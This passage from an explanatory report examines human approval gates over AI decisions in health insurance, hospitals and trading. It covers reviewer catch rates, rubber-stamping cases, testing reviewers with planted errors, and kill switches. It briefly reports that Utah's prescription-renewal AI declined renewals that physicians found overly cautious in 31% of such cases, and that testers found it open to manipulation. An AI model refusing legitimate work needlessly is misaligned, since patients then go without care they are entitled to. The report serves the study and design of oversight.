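If the physician treats a wrongful denial and a needless rejection as equally bad, the best policy with a *d*′ of 1.9 catches only 23% of errors when 4% of letters are wrong, and 7% when 1% are. If a wrongful denial is 24 times as bad as a needless rejection, the best policy catches 83% of errors when 4% of letters are wrong. The insurer therefore has to tell its physicians how much worse a wrongful denial is, and pay for about 80 needless rejections a day without complaining about them.

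Boredom makes rare errors even harder to catch, because the physician has to stay alert through long runs of correct letters. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fits that explanation. Laboratory studies usually contain far more errors than real work. A third or half of the cases may be wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set in which half of the mammograms showed cancer. Participants who keep seeing errors have more reason to look for them, so a firm shouldn't expect its reviewers to match a laboratory's catch rate.

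### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took it as a sign that many users approve by reflex. Wang and colleagues describe how people become "OK-button machines" when one coding task triggers dozens of requests.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove this. The physician with a *d*′ of 1.9 rejects 36 of 500 letters, 12 wrong and 24 correct, and approves 92.8%. A colleague who rejects every fourteenth letter without opening a file also approves about 93%, but catches only 7% of the errors, by luck. If 3% of requests are bad, a flawless reviewer approves 97%.

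*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials in Catalonia agree 96.8% of the time with RisCanvi, software that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest rubber-stamping but don't prove it, because the 18% covers only the high-risk ratings and the officials may mostly have been agreeing with the others.

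Two of Anthropic's other findings are more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do push back on some kinds of request, though plans may also need changes more often than commands do. The correct response to the dangerous command was known, so the testers' 13.6% measures how often they caught it, which an approval rate cannot do.

### Green's objection and Elish's

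Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies assign them, yet the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. An agency that would otherwise have rejected the software buys it because a human will check the results. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before using the algorithm.

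In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, but the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers by taking the blame for failures the operator had little power to prevent. The insurer's log records which physician approved the eight wrong letters, but not which manager gave one physician 500 letters a day. Insurance doctors accused of signing denials in bulk and lawyers who filed fabricated citations were in a similar position, though some of them could have checked what they signed. Financial regulators have also begun to express doubts about human review.

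Defenders of human review reply that it has value even when it misses errors. A patient can call the physician named in the decision letter, ask for the reasons and send a missing test result. The physician can change the decision and, unlike software, can lose their medical licence.

The reply is right about contestability, but it justifies only a named person and a working appeal, not a claim to patients or regulators that the firm's reviewers catch errors. A physician who spent 43 seconds on the letter has few reasons to give. Contesting a decision also takes a patient who is well and confident enough to call. And a firm can offer an appeal to a person without making every decision wait for human review, as British law allows for many automated decisions.

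The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) asks for more. It counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The insurer can meet that standard, and Green's demand for evidence, only by measuring what its reviewers catch. It can also partly address Elish's concern by recording who set the workload and using the gate to limit it. A physician who spends six minutes on each letter can review 60 in six hours, so the gate could hold the sixty-first for someone else.

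### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Agudo and colleagues tested whether people judge better if they commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice. They asked 150 members of the public to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictitious AI gave advice on the cases and was wrong about the last one. Half of the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the advice.

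| | Judged first | Saw the AI's advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement right when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer right when confirming or changing the AI's wrong advice | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own judgement right in both cases where the AI was correct | 35.1% | 63.2% |

People who judged first gave much better initial answers when the AI was wrong. Many then abandoned those answers, and the remaining nine-point difference could be due to chance. They also lost the AI's help in the cases it got right. The participants were not professionals, so the experiment only suggests what physicians would do.

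*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with 70 American physicians, but with no planted errors. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The three-point gap between the two AI groups could be chance, but those who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

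In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, which it already had. The researchers saw signs that it echoed that answer anyway. Builders should withhold the physician's answer until the AI has finished its own analysis.

Other experiments with cognitive forcing, designs that make people think before they accept an answer, have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduce overreliance most often frustrate users the most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs all failed.

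An early judgement may be most useful to the insurer for revealing when the physician disagrees with the AI. If the physician's recorded view differs from the AI's, the gate can send the case to a second physician instead of asking the first to reconsider. This prevents the first physician from backing away from their own judgement, as Agudo and colleagues observed.

### Fewer cases, better chosen

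California law requires a licensed professional to review every denial on medical grounds, so the insurer can't exempt any of those denials from review. It can reduce their number, for example by returning incomplete requests to the doctor before the software drafts a denial. It has more freedom with outputs that no rule requires a person to review.

If 20 of 500 such outputs are wrong and a reviewer has time for 60 careful checks, 60 outputs chosen at random would contain 2.4 errors on average. If a screening program instead picks 60 that include 15 of the errors, and the reviewer catches 80% of those by spending the full six minutes on each output, the reviewer stops 12 errors. The hurried reviewer who glances at all 500 and catches 60% of the errors also stops 12. If the hurried catch rate is really lower than 60%, screening stops more errors. Errors also make up a quarter of the screened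 outputs, which makes it easier for the reviewer to stay alert.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on how competent the reviewers are, but it didn't test reviewers. Flags from a screening program can also mislead them. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people who checked AI-generated video adverts accepted 75% of the product faults that an AI had flagged, although only 46% of its flags matched labels from people who couldn't see the flags.

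The insurer should therefore send the reviewer the case without the program's assessment, and reveal the assessment only after the reviewer has decided. It should also mix in some randomly chosen cases that the program rated safe. Otherwise nobody will learn about the five errors the program missed.

### A second reviewer

If two physicians each miss 40% of errors independently, 16% get past both, and about three wrong letters go out each day instead of eight. But their misses are unlikely to be independent. Suppose five of the 20 wrong letters are wrong because of a hospital note that neither physician can see. If each physician independently catches 12 of the other 15, an average of 0.6 of those get past both, so 5.6 wrong letters go out each day.

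A second check helps most when it differs from the first. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best one found 71, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The experiment tested software and didn't count false alarms, but combining different checks could also work with people. One physician could check the letter against the record, while a second reads the record without the letter and decides what the answer should be. Neither should see the other's decision, or each may rely on the other to be careful.

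Software can also be the second reviewer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which of them helped.

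In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of those it had allowed. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An automated check developed for dangerous commands would also be no help in deciding whether a patient needs a scan.

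### What the reviewer has to see

A reviewer can't catch an error if the screen leaves out the information needed to spot it. For a denial letter, the screen needs to show at least the doctor's request, the coverage rule, the passages of the record that the AI relied on, and a list of documents it looked for and didn't find. That list matters because omissions are hard to notice. The reviewing physician also needs access to the full record.

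Reviewers need evidence they can check quickly, and an explanation from the AI is not a substitute. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. If the letter says that the patient never tried physiotherapy, a link to the treatment history lets the physician check that in seconds, while a fluent paragraph about the decision adds reading without helping the physician check the claim.

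*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked data that an AI had extracted from documents. Both the design of the screen and the information people received beforehand changed how well they caught errors. Warnings are less dependable. They reduced errors in two of the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, but in the third they didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was advising them.

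### Planted errors

Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists, which are simple but may not work, with experiments, which are more informative but cost more. Planting errors is a fairly cheap experiment. The insurer puts letters it knows are wrong into the ordinary queue and counts how many the physicians reject.

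To estimate a catch rate *c* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, it needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*²

planted errors. For a catch rate near 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.24/0.01, or about 93. At three a day, the insurer has its estimate after 31 working days. A margin of five points takes about 369. These numbers apply to whatever group the insurer wants to measure, so 93 errors spread over nine physicians could hide one who approves everything.

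The insurer should also plant letters that a panel has confirmed to be correct. Otherwise a physician could get a perfect score by rejecting every letter. With results from both kinds of letter, the insurer can calculate *d*′ and see whether a poor result comes from weak judgement or from reluctance to reject.

Planted test letters must never reach a patient. The gate can keep a hidden list of them and block them even if the physician approves them. Anthropic's vendor similarly changed only the text of the request, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

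The result is useful only if the planted errors resemble real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on financial summaries, planted figures from the wrong period, figures from another company and numbers with transposed digits. The insurer could plant a superseded coverage rule, another patient's test result or a letter that ignores a recent specialist's report. The best errors to copy are real ones found on appeal, although these leave out the kinds that nobody notices. Physicians who know they are being tested may also read more carefully, so the insurer should keep planting errors and not assume that the measured rate will last once it stops.

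The insurer can then replace its assumed catch rate with a measured one. When it decided which supplier payments should wait for review, it assumed that a reviewer catches 90% of errors, which made a $3 review worthwhile for payments above about $4,760. If the clerks catch only 60% of the planted invoices, the break-even point rises to about $7,140, because each review prevents less harm. The expected loss from missed errors is also four times what the insurer assumed, so some payments it put under "approve" may belong under "forbid".

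## Setting up gates in hospitals and health insurance

An approval gate in a hospital mostly holds back treatment, so a patient goes without an urgent drug if no doctor approves the order. At a health insurer, the gate mostly holds back refusals to pay for treatment. If no physician approves a decision to stop paying for a nursing home stay, the insurer keeps paying and the patient keeps the bed.

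Prior authorization is more complicated. If an insurer holds back a letter refusing a scan, it avoids a wrongful refusal, but the patient still has no scan. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people on Medicare, the federal insurance for Americans who are over 65 or disabled. If one of these insurers misses its deadline, that legally counts as a refusal, and the patient can appeal.

The insurer therefore needs a rule for the request as well as for the letter. It could approve any scan that no physician has decided on by the deadline, because a needless scan mainly costs money, while a missed one may harm the patient. Approving the scan doesn't bypass the gate, because the gate applies to refusals.

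### Software that advises a doctor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians decide, and the FDA explains the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from devices such as heart monitors.
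2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion requires the maker to show doctors the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't require a hospital to check that the doctors look at it.

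The January 2026 guidance relaxed the FDA's reading of the third criterion. In 2022 the agency said exempt software had to offer more than one recommendation. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one, if only one option is "clinically appropriate". *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the FDA didn't define that term. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, says the agency no longer strictly rules out risk scores. The FDA also stopped treating support for time-critical decisions as a reason to fail the third criterion, according to the National Law Review. It made these changes without asking for public comment, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026).

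The new policy makes rubber-stamping easier, because a doctor can accept a single recommendation with one click but has to choose among three options. The fourth criterion still applies, but it may be hard to meet in software for emergencies, because a doctor with seconds to act can't review much.

The exclusion covers software that advises a professional. Software that places orders by itself does more than advise, so a hospital that removes the approval gate may turn exempt software into a regulated device.

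### One antibiotic order

Suppose a patient shows signs of a severe bloodstream infection at 2 am. The hospital's AI agent drafts an order for gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys.

The gate checks the facts behind the order before it alerts anyone. In Zabolotnii's example, a medication order is based on an out-of-date list of the patient's drugs, and the agent must refresh the list before a clinician reviews the order. Here the agent has used a three-day-old kidney test, but the gate accepts only results from the past 24 hours. The agent finds last night's result, which shows that the patient's kidney function has declined, and proposes ceftriaxone instead, which the gate treats as a new proposal.

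The gate also blocks an order if the patient's identity doesn't match, the allergy field is empty, the dose is outside the pharmacy's limits, or the approver has no right to prescribe. A simple program can check all of these conditions.

The doctor's screen shows the drug, dose, route and timing, alongside the patient's weight, kidney result and other drugs, each with its date. It also lists anything the agent looked for and didn't find. The record mentions a mild rash after penicillin in 2009. Most patients with that history tolerate ceftriaxone, a related drug, so a rule that blocked it would often do harm, though ignoring the rash sometimes would too. The doctor therefore has to weigh the risk of a reaction against the need to treat the infection.

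If the doctor doesn't answer within ten minutes, the gate looks for another person and keeps the order blocked.

| Time | What the gate does | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Alerts the doctor on call | Waits |
| 2:10 | Alerts a second doctor and the senior nurse on the ward | Waits |
| 2:20 | Calls the emergency team to the bedside | Waits |
| 2:30 | Cancels the draft | Expires; the doctor at the bedside prescribes directly |

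International guidelines advise giving antibiotics within an hour when a patient may be in septic shock. This schedule leaves half of that hour for examining the patient and preparing the drug. Sending the order automatically at 2:10 would be faster, but nobody would have considered the rash, and nobody can take back a dose once it's given.

If each doctor independently misses one alert in ten, one order in a hundred reaches the emergency team. But a single cardiac arrest could occupy both doctors, so the hospital should choose the second doctor from a different team. Doctors must also be able to prescribe through the ordinary system at any time, so that a fault in the gate never prevents treatment.

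### Planning the kill switch before launch

Before they introduce an AI tool, some American hospital leaders now want a way to switch it off. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) attributes this view to Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and others in health IT. Health-system leaders on a panel summarised in the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) wanted oversight groups that can refuse a tool and that meet often enough to keep up with the technology.

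UCHealth in Colorado uses agents for scheduling, billing and other administration. In a post by Awesome Capital (2026), UCHealth's Dr. Zane says the safeguards include full logs, strict permissions, no access to ordering and an immediate kill switch. Agents start in something like a shadow mode, where staff can compare the agents' output with what people do, and gain autonomy only after proving accurate.

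Hospital leaders gave these descriptions of their own hospitals, without drill results or stopping times. Denying the agent access to medication ordering protects UCHealth's patients from medication errors better than the switch does, because the agent can't place a wrong order while staff look for the switch.

The hospital still needs to plan ahead, because some parts of a kill switch are hard to add later. It needs separate credentials for each tool, a vendor contract that lets it order a stop, and a record of which patients each tool affected. It also needs to know what work the tool replaced. If nurses stopped making hourly checks because software was monitoring patients for sepsis, switching off the software at night is dangerous unless somebody tells the nurses to resume the checks.

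### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether it can gradually relax a gate on prescriptions. In a pilot announced in January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness.

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

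The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the system to 192 drugs and to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days. It excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes of treatment. Physicians check less with each successive phase.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
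| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Only phase one has an approval gate. A simple program can enforce the drug list in every phase, but passing complex cases to a physician depends on the system's own judgement.

The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They asked for more information in the rest, and a second physician reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the system declined to renew, physicians agreed in 69% of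 cases and called the other 31% overly cautious.

The 97% figure is generous. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged the information that the AI had gathered, so they might not notice a diagnosis that the patient forgot to mention. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists changes to the pilot, including improved record requirements, independent validation of the data and the removal of one drug.

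The results also suggest that without a gate, the system would renew 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first physician would have held back about 65 of those for more information, and in about 22 neither physician would have found the renewal appropriate. Under the contract, physicians would review all of these in phase two, after the prescriptions had gone out. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will instead sample 10% of cases in that phase. Physicians would then see only about two of the 22.

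A batch of 250 patients is also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals in phase one, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the 95% upper bound), or 12 in every 1,000 patients. The contract's list of measures includes how often physicians and the AI agree, but no pass mark. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the earlier results will no longer apply to the system in use.

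The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment. The state refused because, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a physician still reviewed every renewal. That answers the board's concern about phase one but not about the later phases, which the department said would begin only after the system had proved safe. The American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

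About three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. By October, the state had expanded the experiment to other companies, and Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

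### Rules on refusing coverage

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny or delay care, so an insurer's gate should hold refusals without slowing approvals. The law also requires the licensed professional who decides to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software must use the patient's own information and can't rely solely on data about a group. State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, which leaves out many Americans with insurance through work.

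The federal rules for Medicare Advantage are similar. An insurer must judge medical necessity from the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review the case before the insurer refuses care as unnecessary. The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but can't end payment based on that prediction alone.

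Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, began its own experiment in January 2026. The WISeR programme pays technology companies in six states to screen requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some knee operations. The companies may use AI, but only a licensed clinician may recommend against payment. The companies earn a share of the savings, so that clinician works for a firm that gains from refusals, an incentive that a gate can't correct.

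Several other states passed laws in 2025:

- Maryland's law resembles California's.
- Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement.
- Texas forbids an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly".
- Nebraska only forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a refusal.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In the best-known case of rubber-stamping, a doctor signed every denial. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the insurer Cigna used a system to check whether the tests and treatments on a claim were ones it accepted for the diagnosis. If they weren't, the claim went to a company doctor to refuse. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

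Refusing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, and would take 30,000 hours at six minutes each. Simple billing mismatches may need less than six minutes, but 1.2 seconds is too short to open a patient's record.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple code-matching, not AI, and sped up payments to doctors. It also said the review came after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. That last point is fair, but a patient whose claim Cigna refused could still face the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action over the system go ahead.

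### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A different problem arises when a company discourages its staff from disagreeing with the software, as a lawsuit alleges UnitedHealth did with nH Predict. The tool predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families of two dead patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the predictions to cut off Medicare Advantage patients' care against their doctors' judgement.

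The plaintiffs rely partly on reporting by the health news site STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT found that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is about five hours for a 20-day prediction. That left staff almost no room for judgement if the goal applied to each patient. If it applied to an average, they had to offset an extra day for one patient by shortening other patients' stays. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports a further allegation that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions.

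UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions. It says those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. The plaintiffs also allege that patients won more than 90% of appeals against the refusals. Even if that is right, it isn't the error rate for all refusals, because few patients appeal and those with strong cases are probably more likely to.

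In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, as Becker's Payer Issues reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. An insurer that tells patients a physician decides may therefore have to defend that statement in court, whatever its regulator requires.

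In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents include internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

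The plaintiffs claim that members overpaid for their insurance. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add the defence that courts can't revise rates filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in September. None of these rulings decides whether the company used the tool unlawfully.

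### Which rules an enforced gate would meet

The rules differ in whether they require a clinician to decide, to sign, or only to have the chance to review. Medicare's conditions for hospitals, for example, require a responsible practitioner to sign, date and time every order.

| Rule | What it requires of a clinician | Would an enforced gate meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exclusion for decision support | Nothing, as long as the software lets the clinician review its basis | The rule doesn't require a gate |
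| Medicare's rule on hospital orders | A signature with date and time | Yes |
| Utah pilot, phase one | A review before the renewal goes out | In part: it ensures the timing, not the quality |
| California, Maryland, Arizona, Medicare Advantage and WISeR | A decision on the individual case | In part: it ensures that the right person acted first |
| Texas | A decision that no automated system even partly made | Perhaps not, if the clinician approves a refusal drafted by AI |
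| Nebraska | A basis for refusal other than AI alone | In part: it can't show what the clinician relied on |

Utah's later phases require even less than a signature rule does. The contract protects clinicians from state discipline when their only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber. The pharmacist then sees a physician's name on a prescription that perhaps no physician has read.

A gate that checked only for a doctor's signature would have accepted Cigna's denials. A gate that required a separate signature for each denial would have stopped doctors from signing 50 at once. The insurer can also block the signature until the doctor has opened the record.

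Such checks would not have addressed the allegations against UnitedHealth, because a physician may read the whole record and still follow the software for fear of being fired. To show that its physicians make the decisions, an insurer must let them disagree with the software without penalty, and keep its targets and disciplinary records as carefully as its approval log.

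## Setting up gates in banking, payments and trading

Trading software may send thousands of orders a second, so a person can't review each one the way a clinician reviews a patient's case. American brokers must instead check every order against automatic limits, and European firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their orders at once. Both rules are older than AI agents but cover them, because they apply no matter what kind of software chose the order.

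### A limit in front of every order

Only an exchange's members can send it orders. Before 2010, some American brokers let customers, often high-speed trading firms, send orders under the broker's name without passing through the broker's checks. Traders called this naked access. The SEC ended it by adopting Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010).

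Under the rule, a broker's system must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and the broker's chief executive must certify that the system complies. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page, that certification is based on periodic tests of the controls.

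These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer whose orders they block can't loosen them. The broker may buy the software from an outside vendor, but not from the customer whose orders it checks. If the customer is itself a registered broker, the broker may let it run some of the regulatory checks, but must keep control of the financial limits. By the same principle, an AI agent that chooses the orders should not be able to change the limits.

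Suppose a broker allows an agent $2 million of orders. Let *X* be the value of the orders it has already sent and *v* the value of the next one. The system sends the order only if

*X* + *v* ≤ $2 million.

A fault makes the agent send orders to buy $50,000 of shares, 100 times a second. The system lets the first 40 through, worth $2 million in total, in less than half a second and rejects the rest. If the shares fall by 1% before the broker can sell them, the broker loses $20,000. Without the limit, the agent would have ordered $3 billion of shares in ten minutes.

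The SEC wanted brokers to measure *X* by orders entered rather than trades completed. In this example, if the system counted only confirmed trades and confirmations took two seconds to arrive, another 200 orders worth $10 million could go out before the total caught up.

### Cancelling every order at once

Article 12 of the EU regulation RTS 6 (reproduced in its British version in *Resilience of Trading Systems*) requires investment firms to have a kill switch. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets it stop one faulty algorithm and leave the others running.

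ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) says a firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders immediately. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, defined the duty by that result when a firm asked whether it needed a single button that cancelled everything. A firm with five trading systems, each with its own button, would have to show that its staff can find and press all five fast enough.

A firm should block new orders before cancelling existing ones, because cancelling doesn't stop the algorithm from sending replacements. Cancelling also doesn't reverse completed trades, and few orders are left to cancel when a fault sends orders that execute within milliseconds, as Knight Capital's did.

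RTS 6, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), also requires pre-trade limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages. A firm must count how many times a trading strategy has run. After a preset number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

RTS 6 also contains a human approval gate, but only for the few orders that are blocked because they break a limit. If a firm still wants to send such an order, its risk management staff must verify it and a designated individual must authorise it. The exception must be temporary, for one specific trade, and only in exceptional circumstances.

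### Why nobody has to approve each order

Knight's faulty server made about 1,500 trades a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. But speed alone wouldn't justify leaving people out. Limits work in trading mainly because the harm they prevent is a loss of money, and a simple program can add up the money at risk before it is lost. Orders for 100 shares are much alike, so a reviewer who studied one would learn little beyond the data the program already has.

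A wrongly rejected order also does limited harm. The firm may miss a profit or carry a risk for longer than it wanted, but usually nobody goes without treatment or loses a home. A broker can therefore set its limits fairly tight and accept some false alarms.

A trading limit has to block the order, because a trader can dismiss a warning. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and by mistake created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which fined the firm in 2024, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up list of warnings without scrolling through it. No AI agent was involved, but an agent's supervisor can dismiss a long list of alerts just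 as easily.

An algorithm can manipulate prices, or lose a little on every trade for months, without exceeding a limit. One firm's limits also aren't based on what other firms' algorithms are doing.

### Lending

A bank can limit an AI system's lending in the same way, with a maximum per loan and per day. These limits protect the bank from bad loans, but they don't help applicants the system wrongly turns down, because it could refuse everyone without exceeding any limit.

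The harm from a refusal depends on facts about the applicant that a reviewer can look for, such as whether a gap in income was parental leave. A bank could therefore let software grant loans within its limits and send proposed refusals to a person, much as the health insurer does with denial letters. American law lets software make the decision, though lenders must notify an applicant of a refusal and either give the specific reasons or say how to get them. In the EU, after the SCHUFA judgment, even a credit score can count as the decision.

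American supervisors' main guidance on the software behind such decisions dates from April 2026 and excludes AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued it together, and the OCC announced it in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how banks should build, test and monitor their models.

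The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A conventional credit score fits that definition. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and it also excludes simple rule-based software. If a bank's agent consults a credit score and then passes a loan through a gate, the guidance covers the score but not the agent or the gate.

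The OCC also says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards, that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism, and that it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank's general duty to operate safely and soundly still applies to whatever software it uses, including agents, but the bank has no description of what supervisors would regard as good practice for an agent. The three agencies said they planned to ask "in the near future" for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

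FINRA has been more specific with brokers. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, it warned that AI agents may act without a person's validation, exceed the authority the user intended, and take so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions, but it left the choice of gates to the firms.

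### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The most detailed international advice comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from many countries. It published a draft in June 2026 and a final report on 15 October. Its 12 practices are voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes, and a firm may adapt them to its size and risks. The tenth is human oversight in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use of AI.

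The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists six common forms of oversight. The table's last column adds what would happen under each form if the responsible person did nothing.

| Form of oversight | The FSB's example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves each health insurance claim | The claim waits |
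| AI-in-the-loop | Staff respond to alerts that AI generates | The alert goes unanswered |
| Human-on-the-loop | Staff take over from a chatbot when a customer is frustrated | The chatbot carries on |
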